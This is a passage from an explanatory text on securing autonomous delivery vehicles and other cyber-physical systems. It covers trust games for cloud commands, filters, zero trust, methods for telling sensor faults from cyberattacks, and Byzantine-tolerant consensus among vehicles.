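An attacker gains little from controlling a service that vehicles ignore, so the vehicle's rule affects how hard he tries to break in. That effort affects *p*, which the rule depends on. Pawlick and colleagues look for a value of *p* that is consistent with both games, and call the result a Gestalt equilibrium.

In FlipIt, each side settles on a pace that depends on what its moves cost and what control is worth to it. When resets are cheap enough relative to the stakes, the equations in *Flip the Cloud* reduce to

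*p* = ½ × (cost of a reset / cost of a break-in) × (value of control to attacker / value to defender)

Suppose a break-in costs ten times as much as a reset. If vehicles obeyed every command, control of the service might be worth as much to the attacker as to the company, and *p* would be 5 percent. That is above the 1 percent threshold for extreme commands, so the vehicles should ignore them. Suppose that when vehicles obey only mild commands, control is worth just 30 percent as much to the attacker as to the company. Then *p* falls to 1.5 percent, which is still too high for obeying extreme commands but well below the 10 percent threshold for mild ones. Neither side gains by changing its pace, so this is the combined equilibrium.

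In this equilibrium, the attacker sends mild commands, which do less damage, because the vehicle would ignore extreme ones. The vehicle obeys mild commands even though some are hostile, because the genuine ones do more good in total than the hostile ones do harm. Refusing extreme commands prevents the worst damage and makes the service less attractive to attack.

### What a filter for extreme commands achieves

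A filter that blocks only extreme commands restricts an attacker, but he can still send any command within the limit. The steering model in *Flip the Cloud* shows how much he could still do. In this model, the onboard controller steers the vehicle back towards the centre of the lane, turning the wheels more the further the vehicle has strayed.

Suppose the controller applies 2 degrees of correction for each metre the vehicle is off the line, and the filter allows commands within 2 degrees of the controller's choice. The attacker always commands 2 degrees further left than the controller would. The vehicle drifts left until the controller's correction cancels the extra 2 degrees, one metre from the line. It stays there as long as the attacker keeps sending commands, and no single command looks extreme. A limit of 1 degree would halve the drift but would also block more genuine commands.

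In *iSTRICT*, Pawlick, Chen and Zhu (2018) tested a similar filter in simulation. Two vehicles tried to hold set positions using readings from their own sensors and from remote sources, some of which an attacker could falsify. The filter compared each reading with the vehicle's own prediction. A score combined the vehicles' errors and control effort, and lower was better. The score averaged 191,463 over ten runs when attackers sent large false readings and the vehicles used them. With the filter on, the average fell to 42,531, but it rose to 93,448 when the attackers switched to smaller errors that passed the filter.

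The filter was therefore well worth having, but attackers who adapted to it restored about a third of the damage it had prevented. A company that tested it only against extreme readings would underestimate by more than half the damage an adaptive attacker could cause. The simulation is small and measures damage in arbitrary units, so the direction of the change matters more than the exact fraction.

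### Several services at once

*iSTRICT* also extends the model to a vehicle that uses several services. The attacker and defender play a separate FlipIt game for each service, but the vehicle makes all its trust decisions together, because the value of one reading depends on the others. The vehicle loses little by ignoring a doubtful satellite reading if its cameras already give a good position, but the same reading might be worth the risk if the cameras gave none.

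The cost of attack can differ greatly between services. In one example with four services, an attacker would pay $10,000 and $12,000 to capture two of them, while the defender would pay only $50 and $30 to recover them. In the model, the defender kept full control of those two. The other two cost $2,000 and $800 to capture and remained open to attack. A single level of trust for the whole cloud would have been too low for the first two services or too high for the others.

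In another simulation, new malware made the satellite data easier to attack, and the chance that an attacker controlled it rose from 3 to 10 percent. The vehicles nearly collided, although every false reading was small enough to pass the filter. The average score over ten runs was 923,300, mostly because of three very bad runs, and the median was about 245,000. When the vehicles ignored the satellite data, the average was 133,043.

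Pawlick and colleagues argue that vehicles would not ignore the data for long. Attackers would have no reason to capture a service that nobody used, so the service would become safe, the vehicles would start using it again, and the attackers would return. The researchers propose that the vehicle trust the service only some of the time, with a probability that keeps the attacker's share at the threshold. This gave an average score of 136,873, slightly worse than ignoring the data but far better than always trusting it. In theory, it also limits *p*, however few resources attacks require.

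The argument for this ceiling seems to have a gap. *iSTRICT* assumes that a service the vehicle ignores is worth nothing to either side. If the vehicle uses a service half the time, control of it is then worth half as much to both the attacker and the defender. The attacker breaks in less often and the defender resets less often, and these changes cancel out in the formula for *p* above. Partial trust would lower *p* if the defender had some other reason to keep protecting the service, such as customer records stored on the same computers. A delivery company probably has such a reason, but it should check before relying on the ceiling.

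### Attackers with other aims, and unsound controllers

Both models assume that the attacker would rather have the vehicle obey him than ignore him. This fits a thief who wants to steer the vehicle into a yard, but a saboteur might prefer the vehicle to ignore the service. He could send wild commands until the vehicle rejected the service, and it would then miss a genuine warning about a closed bridge. The rule for a single command may still be right in this case, but the forecast of *p* would be wrong, because ignoring the service would no longer discourage the attack.

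The equilibrium also requires each side to know roughly what the other's moves cost and how much the other values control. Real attackers may misjudge these things or may not calculate at all. The combined model is therefore more reliable for testing a policy than for producing an exact *p*. The company can ask how an attacker who knew the vehicle's rule would respond, and whether the rule would still make sense given that response.

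The most serious assumption is that the onboard controller is sound. *Flip the Cloud* assumes that the car's own instruments measure its position and heading accurately, and *iSTRICT* assumes that the local sensors are secure. But if the delivery vehicle's onboard controller relies partly on satellite navigation, an attacker can spoof the receiver so that the vehicle seems to be a metre too far left. The controller will then try to steer right, so a hostile command to steer right will look mild. A genuine command to stay in the lane may look extreme, in which case the filter will block it.

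This error also affects the payoffs. The loss *L* measures how much worse it is to obey a hostile command than to do what the vehicle would do otherwise. If the attacker has also corrupted the onboard controller, ignoring the command may be just as harmful as obeying it. Calculating *p* more precisely will not help in that case, because the vehicle has no safe alternative to obeying.

### Zero trust

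Security engineers have a broader response to components that may be compromised, called zero trust. Traditional network security puts a barrier between a trusted inside and an untrusted outside, but an attacker who gets in can often move around freely. A zero-trust system checks each request, even from inside the network, and gives each user, device and program only the access it needs for its task. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has published a standard description of this approach.

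In *Zero-Trust Cyber Resilience*, Ge and Zhu (2023) connect it to the two games. They define a component's trust score as the probability that it is not hostile. A cloud service starts with a score of 1 − *p*, where *p* comes from FlipIt. The system then updates the score using the component's behaviour and any security alarms. In the £1 and £99 example, a service with a score of 99 percent is exactly at the threshold, so even slightly suspicious behaviour would make the vehicle stop obeying it.

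Checking everything as strictly as possible takes time and money, and a steering command that arrives late may be useless. Ge and Zhu therefore change the slogan to "never trust, verify strategically", meaning the system should check more thoroughly where the risk justifies it. The delivery vehicle might accept a new delivery time after a routine check but require separate confirmation before leaving its planned route.

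Many zero-trust checks verify identity, which is not the main problem when the genuine service has been compromised. *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets* (Gonzales, Liesdyanto and colleagues, 2026) tested several zero-trust checks on a small ground robot. A security chip proved the robot's identity at startup in about a third of a second, and the robot monitored the timing of its commands for disturbances that would reveal tampering in transit. The timing check detected the forged commands in these tests, but the attacker was an outsider interfering with the radio link, and a compromised cloud service would pass both checks.

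Limiting access helps more in that case. If the cloud service can propose routes but cannot steer, an attacker who captures it can do less damage. Verification lowers *p* in the rule, while limited access lowers *L*. If the limit reduces the loss caused by a hostile command from £99 to £9 and leaves the £1 gain unchanged, the threshold rises from 1 percent to 10 percent. The company gets this benefit even if it does not know how often attackers break in.

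Carmakers have not yet applied this approach fully inside vehicles. *Lightweight Zero Trust via Automotive SDN* (Wiemer and Wagner, 2026) reports that vehicles' internal networks still treat a part installed at the factory as trustworthy for a service life of 15 years or more. Thieves have exploited this by connecting to exposed wiring and imitating trusted parts. Wiemer and Wagner propose encrypting each internal link with its own key. An attacker who captured a door module, for example, could not read or forge messages on links for which the module had no key. A central controller could replace keys or cut off a suspect part while the vehicle was in use.

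The design assumes that the vehicle's main computer, which runs this controller, has not been compromised. If the delivery vehicle ran both the controller and its onboard steering on the same computer, an attacker who took over that computer could steer the vehicle without sending it commands from the cloud.

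## Telling an attack from a fault

The delivery vehicle's satellite receiver reports a position 40 metres from where the cameras place it. If a connector has corroded, a mechanic can replace it and the vehicle can go back to work. If someone is spoofing the receiver, the mechanic will replace a sound part, and the new one will report the same false position. Barbeau, Carle and colleagues (2019) make the same point about attacks on factories, power plants and vehicles in *Next Generation Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, where they explain that repّair fixes a fault but doesn't help when an attacker makes a sound part look broken. Conversely, a company that mistakes corrosion for an attack may spend a day changing its cryptographic keys while the connector gets worse.

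Most alarms indicate only an anomaly, meaning behaviour outside the normal range, which either an attack or a fault could cause. To find the cause, engineers look for effects that a fault could produce but an attack could not, or for traces that an attacker leaves elsewhere.

### A test based on distance

Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, propose a test for attacks on the commands that reach a machine's actuators, the parts such as motors and brakes that control its movement. A diagnostic program uses a model of how the machine responds to commands. When the machine moves differently from the model's prediction, the program estimates the extra push that would account for the difference. Control engineers call this push an unknown input.

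An attacker who tampers with commands can push the machine only through its actuators, and so only in certain directions. Faults also push it in particular directions, which engineers can work out beforehand by studying how each part fails. The test therefore scores an unknown input by its distance from the nearest input an attack could produce, minus its distance from the nearest input a fault could produce. A negative score means an attack, a positive score means a fault, and a score of zero is inconclusive.

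Roy and Dey's example has two measured quantities. One unit of attack pushes them by 3 and 2, which they write as *B* = (3, 2), and one unit of fault pushes them by 2 and 5, or *E* = (2, 5). On a graph, all possible attacks lie on the line through zero and (3, 2), and all possible faults lie on the line through zero and (2, 5). The score of an unknown input *η* is

*M*(*η*) = distance from *η* to the attack line − distance from *η* to the fault line

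The input (3, 2) is on the attack line and 11/√29 from the fault line, so it scores about −2.04. The input (2, 5) is on the fault line and 11/√13 from the attack line, so it scores about +3.05.

Roy and Dey simulated one fault and one attack, and the test identified both. But for the first 0.2 seconds of the fault, the score was zero or below because the program's estimate had not settled. A vehicle that acted on the first score could have mistaken the fault for an attack.

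The score also cannot show that an input resembles neither an attack nor a fault. For example, an input of (−2, 3) is 3.6 from the attack line and 3.0 from the fault line. It is far from both, but its score of +0.63 counts it as a fault. An engineer should look at the two distances as well as their difference.

The test depends on two assumptions. The first is that a fault and an attack never happen together. If an attack of (3, 2) coincides with a fault of (2, 5), the combined input is (5, 7), which scores +1.01, so the test reports a fault. A thief who waited for a worn part to malfunction could therefore hide a modest attack.

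The second assumption is that no one has tampered with the sensor readings. If an attacker falsifies them too, the program will estimate the wrong input and measure its distances from the wrong place. This is a serious limitation. Barbeau and colleagues reviewed a series of major incidents, including malware that destroyed more than 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility, and concluded that all of them involved forged measurements.

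### Attacks that mimic faults

Roy and Dey add the corollary that an attack will be indistinguishable from a fault if the attacker can send the command *B*†*Ef*. Here *Ef* is the effect of a fault of size *f*, and *B*† is a matrix that finds the command whose effect comes closest to *Ef*.

This condition is too weak because a closest command always exists, just as every point has a nearest point on a line. In the example, the attack closest to the fault (2, 5) has a size of 16/13 and pushes the system by about (3.69, 2.46). That input scores about −2.51, so the test still identifies it as an attack. An attacker can mimic a fault exactly only if the attack and fault sets share a direction, so that some command has the same effect as some fault. In this example, the two sets are lines that meet only at zero, where there is neither an attack nor a fault, so no attack can exactly mimic a fault.

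A real attacker may not need to mimic a fault exactly, because the estimate contains errors. An error of about 1.07 in the worst direction would move (3, 2) to a score of zero. He may also have more than one channel. The attacks in the example lie on one line because the attacker has only one channel, but with two independent channels he could reach every point on the graph and copy any fault. A vehicle has steering, a motor and brakes, so its engineers should check whether the sets of possible attacks and faults overlap before they rely on the test. If they do, measuring another quantity that attacks and faults affect differently, such as the current the motor draws, might separate them again.

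### Checking both ends of the link

An attacker on the network can change a command and then alter the readings that would reveal the change. To deal with this, *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (Xue, Shen and colleagues, 2025) places one check at the controller and another at the machine.

Suppose a remote controller is steering the delivery vehicle down a straight street. An attacker changes its command to a left turn and alters the readings sent back to show the vehicle going straight. The check at the controller compares these readings with its predictions and finds no mismatch. A second check, on the vehicle, runs a copy of the controller on the true readings to compute the command that should have arrived. The left turn does not match that command, so the second check raises an alarm.

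Worn steering that pulls to the left has the opposite effect. The controller receives true readings that do not match its predictions, so the first check raises an alarm. The controller then sends a sensible correction, which matches the command predicted by the vehicle's copy, so the second check raises no alarm.

In a drone simulation, a fault set off only the first check and a stealthy attack set off only the second. A fault and a stealthy attack together usually set off both. The exception was a replay attack, in which the attacker sends old recordings of normal readings. The recordings also hid the fault, so only the second check went off.

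The vehicle's copy can predict a command only if it has the controller's goal. Xue and colleagues assume that this goal stays fixed or follows a known pattern. A cloud service that diverts the vehicle around a new roadblock would break this assumption, because it uses information the vehicle doesn't have. In *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies*, Taheri, Khorasani and colleagues (2020) instead have the two ends of the link exchange estimates, and generate separate signals for faults and attacks so that engineers can diagnose both at once. They assume that the attacker may know the whole design and interfere with the link, but does not control every channel.

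Another way to find tampering is to compare copies of the same reading. In *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) study networks of small power sources such as rooftop solar panels, comparing what the device measured with what the network packet carried and what the control program logged. In one case, all three copies showed the same abnormal value, which pointed to a fault. In another, the device had measured about 1,157,000 while the packet and the log both showed about 1,430,000, so someone had changed the value on the way. In a third, all three copies were normal, but a value later in the program did not follow from them, which pointed to an attacker who had altered the computer's memory.

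Ahsan and colleagues also show how to fool the method. A faulty device measured about 1,972,000, and an attacker changed the value in the packet to about 1,897,000. Because the copies no longer matched, the method correctly diagnosed an attack but missed the fault, so nobody would have repaired the device. Ahsan and colleagues describe five cases in all and do not estimate how often the method is wrong.

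This method has a larger gap for the delivery vehicle. A spoofed signal enters through the antenna, before the vehicle first records its position. The receiver, the message and the log would all show the same false position, so under these rules the vehicle would diagnose a fault.

### Combining network and physical evidence

*CyPhERS* (Müller, Bao and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that monitors a machine's physical readings and network traffic together. The system learns only from normal operation, so it needs no examples of past attacks or faults.

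In the first of its two stages, CyPhERS uses a separate forecasting model to predict each signal's next value. Müller and colleagues tested the system on a laboratory water network with eight tanks, where it tracked the water level in each tank and 42 features of the network traffic, such as the number of packets each device received. It flagged a signal when the model's average error over ten seconds was at least 50 percent larger than any it had made on normal test data. Each flag recorded whether the value was too high or too low, and whether data had frozen or gone missing.

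In the second stage, a person or a program compares the pattern of flags with a set of rules. The main rules depend on whether the traffic contains signs of intrusion, such as contact with an unknown device or unusual connection requests.

| Physical readings | Network traffic | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Normal | Physical fault |
| Normal | Abnormal, with signs of intrusion | Attack with no physical effect so far |
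| Normal | Abnormal, without signs of intrusion | Network fault |
| Abnormal | Abnormal, with signs of intrusion | Attack with a physical effect |
| Abnormal | Abnormal, without signs of intrusion | Network fault with a physical effect |

More detailed rules identify particular events. If one tank is too empty, the tank connected to it is too full, and network traffic is normal, the likely cause is a leak or a failed pump or valve between them. If two controllers both contact an unknown device at the same time, someone is probably intercepting and altering their messages.

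The test data contained 20 attacks and nine faults. In eight of the attacks, an intruder altered messages between devices. Five cut a device off by flooding it with requests, and seven scanned devices for weaknesses. The faults were three leaks and six breakdowns of sensors or pumps. Müller and colleagues report that the patterns identified every type of attack and fault. In the first of three test scenarios, the network flags for all five attacks came before the water levels changed, which might have given an operator time to act. The patterns also revealed mistakes in the data, including an attack record that named the wrong flow sensor.

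Because of those mistakes, Müller and colleagues did not calculate detection rates. They also matched the patterns to the rules by hand, so the tests show that the flags contain useful information but not how well an automatic system would interpret them. The tanks fill and empty in a regular cycle, which is much easier to forecast than city traffic.

The attacks were also easier to recognise than some real ones would be, because they came from a computer that did not belong on the network. If a compromised cloud service sent the vehicle a false map over its normal connection, only the physical readings would look abnormal, and the rules would point to a physical fault.

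*Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020) suggests looking at how many devices change together, on the grounds that faults strike individual devices at random, while an attacker may have to change a sensor and an actuator together to stay hidden. This test could help expose the false map, but it would misclassify snow on every camera as an attack, and an attack that needs to corrupt only one component as a fault.

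### What an attack flag means

Most of the attacks that a good detector reports can be false alarms, because faults are much more common than attacks. Suppose that attacks cause 2 percent of the anomalies in the company's fleet, and that a detector flags 90 percent of attacks and 5 percent of faults. Out of 10,000 anomalies, 200 are attacks and 9,800 are faults. The detector flags 180 of the attacks and 490 of the faults, so only 27 percent of the 670 flagged anomalies are attacks.

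Now suppose attackers learn to mimic faults, and the detector flags only 10 percent of attacks. It flags 20 attacks and still flags 490 faults, so only 4 percent of flags are attacks. The total number of flags falls from 670 to 510, which the company could easily mistake for an improvement.

Unflagged anomalies are a bigger problem. The number of missed attacks rises from 20 to 180, and the chance that an unflagged anomaly is an attack rises from 0.2 percent to 1.9 percent. That chance was 2 percent before the detector ran, so the company now learns almost nothing from the absence of a flag.

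If a second detector with the original error rates also flagged the anomaly, and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, the 27 percent would rise to 87 percent. Independence is unlikely if both detectors rely on the same camera.

The 2 percent is also an average over all trips. If attacks cause a fifth of the anomalies near the empty yard when the vehicle is carrying prescription drugs, 82 percent of the original detector's flags in those conditions would be real attacks. The company should therefore set the starting figure according to the place, the cargo, and what it knows about anyone's motive for an attack.

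### Detectors and adaptive attackers

The fall from 90 percent to 10 percent is a made-up example. Most tests of detectors could not reveal such a fall because they use recorded or scripted attacks. *StealthCup* (Kern, Steffan and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which human attackers could adapt. Twelve teams with 52 members in total, mostly from professional security companies, attacked copies of a company network connected to a simulated water pump. They saw the detectors' alerts almost immediately and lost points for each one. They could also reset the network and try again.

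Before the competition, the organisers tried out their planned attacks, and the two open-source detectors they had tuned caught every one. During the competition, the teams used 32 techniques, 11 of which triggered no alert from any of seven detector configurations. The two results are not quite comparable, because the teams were free to depart from the plan, which a scripted test does not allow.

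False alarm rates varied widely between detectors. Kern and colleagues examined three teams' alerts in detail and found that harmless events caused 68 to 95 percent of the alerts from Wazuh and 0 to 14 percent of those from Suricata, the two open-source detectors. One commercial product raised no false alarms, and another had a rate of 22 to 33 percent. The live alerts gave the teams more help than most intruders get, and the detectors had to separate attacks from normal activity rather than from faults. Even so, the competition gives good reason to doubt a detection rate based only on attacks the designers chose.

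Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues (2026), in *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*, trained an AI model that takes in both images and text to work out a vehicle's manoeuvre from its front camera and its speed, acceleration and rate of turn. The detector compares this with the manoeuvre that the satellite positions imply. If the camera shows a right turn and the positions show a left turn, it reports spoofing.

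Aldeen and colleagues drove a car around Tuscaloosa, Alabama, and added false satellite positions to the recordings. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it detected with the share of its alarms that were correct, was 94 to 95 percent. It detected every false turn and every case in which a stationary car seemed to move. When the false position stayed fixed while the car moved, its accuracy was 88 to 93 percent.

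These results are strong for the three attacks tested, but the attacker did not adapt to the detector. Aldeen and colleagues exclude attacks that leave the apparent manoeuvre unchanged, so the test does not cover the thief who shifts the vehicle's position a metre at a time. They also exclude attacks that make all the sensors agree. The detector may also be unable to tell attacks from faults, because a broken receiver can freeze too, and a mismatch with the camera shows that the position is wrong but not why.

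Slow drift can also get past detectors that compare a drone's readings with its predicted motion, as *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) notes. A worn sensor may drift in the same way, so the attack may be mistaken for a fault even after a detector flags it.

Detectors that learn from data give attackers another target. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) describes research in which attackers corrupted the data a detector used to learn its alarm threshold, and other work in which small, calculated changes to industrial readings defeated current detectors. It found only one formal guarantee against such attacks, which was not based on a physical law.

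Some researchers design for an adaptive attacker from the start. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows everything about the system and keeps every false reading within the detector's tolerance. The paper's defence uses a set of sensors that the attacker cannot tamper with. A company that wants this protection has to choose those sensors and secure them.

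### When to stop diagnosing

A vehicle in traffic cannot investigate for long, so its program should first check whether the diagnosis would change what it does. Suppose that the receiver and the cameras disagree and the company estimates the following losses:

| Action | Loss if it is a fault | Loss if it is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the receiver and carry on | £5 | £1,000 |
| Ignore the satellites and drive slowly by camera | £20 | £60 |
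| Shut down and send a security team | £100 | £50 |

If the chance of an attack is 27 percent, the expected losses of the three actions are about £274, £31 and £87, so the vehicle should drive by camera. Driving by camera would not be the best action if the company knew the cause, but it is acceptable for both an attack and a fault. On these figures, it has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of an attack is between 1.6 and 89 percent. The company therefore does not need to know whether a flag means a 4 percent or an 82 percent chance of an attack, because the vehicle should drive by camera in either case.

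The table also gives a limit on how long to wait for a diagnosis. With a perfect diagnosis, the vehicle would restart the receiver after a fault and shut down after an attack, for an average loss of about £17, which is £14 less than the loss from driving by camera. If each second of waiting costs £2, a perfect test justifies a delay of at most about seven seconds, and an imperfect one justifies a shorter delay.

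In fog, driving by camera might cost £300 whatever the cause. Without a diagnosis, the best action is then to shut down, at an expected loss of £87. A perfect diagnosis would save about £69 of that. Delaying for more diagnosis is worthwhile when every available action would be costly under one explanation or the other, and when the diagnosis could change which action is chosen. The cost of waiting should include the harm an attacker could do in the meantime, especially if the vehicle is still steering by the false position.

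When there is time for checks, the vehicle should begin with quick ones that an attacker would find hard to fake. Elmiger, Marti and Studer (2025), in *GNSS Jammer and Spoofer Mitigation via Multi-Antenna Processing*, use several antennas to test whether satellite signals arrive from directions that fit their apparent distances. Genuine signals come from satellites spread across the sky, while a thief with one transmitter sends all the fake signals from the same place. A corroded connector would not have that effect, so a failed check is evidence of an attack as well as of an error. Elmiger and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, and Aldeen and colleagues note that many vehicles lack the necessary antennas. A cheaper check on signal strength works less well in cities, where reflections from buildings cause false alarms.

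The vehicle can then compare the receiver's own record with the messages and logs, and look for unknown devices on its network. It should save these records before anyone restarts the receiver, because a restart may erase them. It should give little weight to checks that depend on the suspect component.

A program can also keep gathering evidence while it acts. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) treats each alarm as uncertain evidence and combines it with active learning, in which the system seeks out informative data. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, the method did substantially better than existing ones, especially when attacks were long or affected several sensors. Nobody has yet shown that it works on a real vehicle.

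If attackers may be mimicking faults, the company should change how it treats unflagged anomalies. With the original detector, an unflagged anomaly has a 0.2 percent chance of being an attack, and restarting the receiver is the best response. If attackers mimic faults, the chance rises to 1.9 percent, just above the 1.6 percent limit. The vehicle should then ignore the satellites after every anomaly, flagged or not, until the receiver passes a check that the attacker cannot easily fake.

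## Combining components when some may be lying

When the satellite receiver and the cameras disagree about the vehicle's position, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. A third source, such as the wheel sensors, can break the tie if the vehicle accepts the position most of its components report. This works less well when an attacker controls some of the components, because the attacker will choose the false readings that distort the result most.

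### Majority voting

Suppose three sensors each report whether a vehicle is on its planned street, and each is wrong 1 percent of the time. The majority is wrong only when at least two sensors are wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 percent.

If there is also a 0.5 percent chance that one attacker controls all three sensors, the majority is wrong about 0.53 percent of the time, and the attacker causes 94 percent of those errors.

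Adding more copies of the same sensor hardly helps if an attacker can control five as easily as three. With five sensors, independent errors would mislead the majority only about 0.001 percent of the time, but the total chance of a misled majority would still be 0.50 percent. If the company instead keeps three sensors but makes them so different that the chance of one attacker controlling two or more falls to 0.05 percent, the total falls to 0.08 percent.

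How components differ determines which threats they protect against. Using satellite receivers from three suppliers protects the vehicle against a bug or a malicious update in one supplier's software, but a thief with a transmitter can fool all three at once because they rely on the same satellite signals. A wheel sensor works on a different physical principle, so the transmitter has no effect on it.

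Sensors that look different can still share a weakness. For example, the cameras may rely on a map from the cloud service, or the wheel sensors may measure distance from the last satellite position. The company should trace everything each vote depends on before it treats the votes as independent.

Sensors are also rarely equally accurate, and a majority vote ignores this. Suppose a vehicle close to a crossing is wrong 1 percent of the time about whether a pedestrian is there, and two vehicles further away are each wrong 30 percent of the time. A majority vote of the three is wrong 9.4 percent of the time, so the nearest vehicle would do better alone. *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues, 2025) proposes ranking vehicles by the quality of their view, using factors such as distance and angle. In one version, a vehicle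 drops its own conclusion only when all the better-placed vehicles it consults disagree with it.

Ranking vehicles by their reported distance from the crossing works when errors are honest, such as a misread image. But an attacker could report a false position beside the crossing and put their vehicle at the top of the ranking. The ranking is safe only if it uses evidence that does not come from the vehicles it ranks.

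### The Byzantine generals

Inside one vehicle, a single computer can collect the sensors' readings and count the votes. The problem is harder when several computers must each reach the same decision, such as which vehicle will cross a narrow bridge first. A compromised component can then send different messages to different computers. Lamport, Shostak and Pease analysed this problem in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). They imagined a group of generals, some of whom may be traitors, camped around a city and communicating only by messenger.

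A commander sends his lieutenants an order to attack or retreat. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. A commander and two lieutenants cannot guarantee this if one of the three is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. Lieutenant 1 can't tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders, because he receives the same messages in both cases. He has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat whenever the commander tells him to. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

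Among four generals, the loyal ones can agree on an order even if one general is a traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, and each follows the majority of the three versions he now has. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has at least two true versions, so he follows the commander's order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on exactly what they received, so they have the same three versions and make the same choice.

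Coping with *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals, so two traitors require seven generals and three require ten. Lamport and colleagues prove this by contradiction. If a method let 3*m* generals cope with *m* traitors, three generals could use it by each playing the parts of *m* generals. One traitor among the three would control only *m* parts, which the method can handle. Three generals could then cope with one traitor, which is impossible.

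The same limit applies even if the generals need only rough agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of one another. The number of messages also grows quickly, because the generals must pass on reports of reports. Their method takes 9 messages with four generals, one of them a traitor, and 156 with seven generals, two of them traitors.

Signed messages remove the limit. If nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter what he signed, Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent an order from a loyal commander. If a commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants can compare them, see that he is a traitor, and follow a rule they agreed on beforehand, such as retreating. Three generals can now cope with one traitor, and larger groups with any number.

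Signatures let the vehicles agree, but if a compromised cloud service signs a false map, the vehicles may all agree on that map. Lamport and colleagues accept that their method cannot correct a faulty input device and recommend using several separate devices for important inputs. The method also assumes that messages between honest components arrive, but a thief with a jammer can block them.

### Discarding extreme values

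Vehicles may also need to agree on a number, such as a common speed on an icy road. In one simple method, each vehicle repeatedly averages its own figure with those it receives from other vehicles. A single compromised vehicle can control the result by always reporting the same figure. If two honest vehicles start at 30 km/h and a third always reports 60, the honest ones move to 40, then about 47, then about 51, and gradually approach 60.

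In *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (2013), LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues studied a rule that prevents this. Each vehicle assumes that at most *F* of its neighbours are lying. It discards the *F* highest figures above its own and the *F* lowest figures below its own. If there are fewer than *F* figures on either side, it discards all the figures on that side. It then averages the rest with its own figure.

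Suppose four honest vehicles start at 28, 30, 31 and 33, a liar reports 60 to all of them, and *F* is 1. Every honest vehicle discards the 60, and after one round one is at 30.5 and the other three are at about 31.3. As long as no vehicle has more than *F* lying neighbours, the honest vehicles' figures always stay within their starting range, here 28 to 33, and the vehicles do not need to find out who is lying.

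But they may never agree. Agreement requires enough vehicles to hear from at least *F* + 1 vehicles outside their own group, because a vehicle can discard *F* outside figures. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with two groups of four, in which each vehicle hears from everyone in its own group and from two vehicles in the other. Suppose *F* is 2, no vehicle is lying, and one group starts at 30 and the other at 40. Every vehicle discards both outside figures, so none ever changes speed.

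The company also has to choose *F*. If it is too low, some lies get through, and if it is too high, the vehicles discard honest information. An attack can suddenly change the right value. For instance, if the vehicles are comparing position errors, one transmitter could corrupt the figures from every vehicle in the same street.

Even with the right *F*, an attacker can report figures within the honest range and pull the group towards whichever end of that range he prefers. Like the filter for extreme commands, the rule may block a genuine warning. If one vehicle has found black ice and proposes 10 km/h while the others propose about 30, its neighbours will discard its figure.

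### Evidence from outside the messages

Some methods judge neighbours by evidence other than the figures they report. A vehicle with suitable antennas can check whether a radio message comes from the direction of the sender's claimed position, and whether several supposed senders are transmitting from the same place. Each check can give a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for more trustworthy messages. A single score is unreliable, but over many messages an honest neighbour should average higher than a liar. Earlier researchers proved that honest agents can use such scores to reach agreement even when most of the group is malicious, provided the malicious agents attack all the time.

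*Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* (Akgün, Aydın and colleagues, 2025) extended this to agents that attack only some of the time. In its simulation, a message scores 0.7 on average when its sender is not attacking and 0.3 when it is. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would catch a neighbour that always attacks, but one that attacks in 30 percent of its messages would average 0.58 and pass.

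In the new method, each vehicle adds up each neighbour's scores and ignores any neighbour whose total is too far below the highest. After *n* messages, it allows a gap of up to about √(*n* ln *n*), where ln is the natural logarithm. Gaps between honest neighbours come from chance and tend to grow more slowly than this limit. A neighbour that attacks at a steady rate falls behind in proportion to *n*, so its gap eventually exceeds the limit.

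This can take a long time. With the averages above, a neighbour that always attacks should pass the limit after about 20 messages, one that attacks half the time after about 120, and one that attacks a tenth of the time after about 5,400. Akgün and colleagues prove that the method also works when attacks become steadily rarer, as long as they don't become too rare. With the same averages, their guarantee requires about 1,500 attacks in the first 10,000 messages and about 19,000 in the first million, so it doesn't cover an attacker who strikes only once.

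The simulation had 20 honest agents and 30 malicious ones. The honest agents collected scores for 25 steps before they began averaging. They identified constant attackers by about step 20 and intermittent ones later, and by step 200 they made almost no mistakes. They came close to agreement under all four patterns of attack, but the attackers that took longest to identify shifted the agreed value the most. That value can even fall outside the honest agents' starting range. The rule for discarding extreme figures would prevent this, but this method has the advantage that it can cope with a dishonest majority.

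This method requires every honest agent to have an honest neighbour, and honest neighbours to score equally well on average. An honest vehicle in a street full of radio reflections might score lower than the others, and they would eventually ignore it. Radio evidence also doesn't help against a compromised cloud service that sends false data from its usual address.

### One dishonest vehicle among 36

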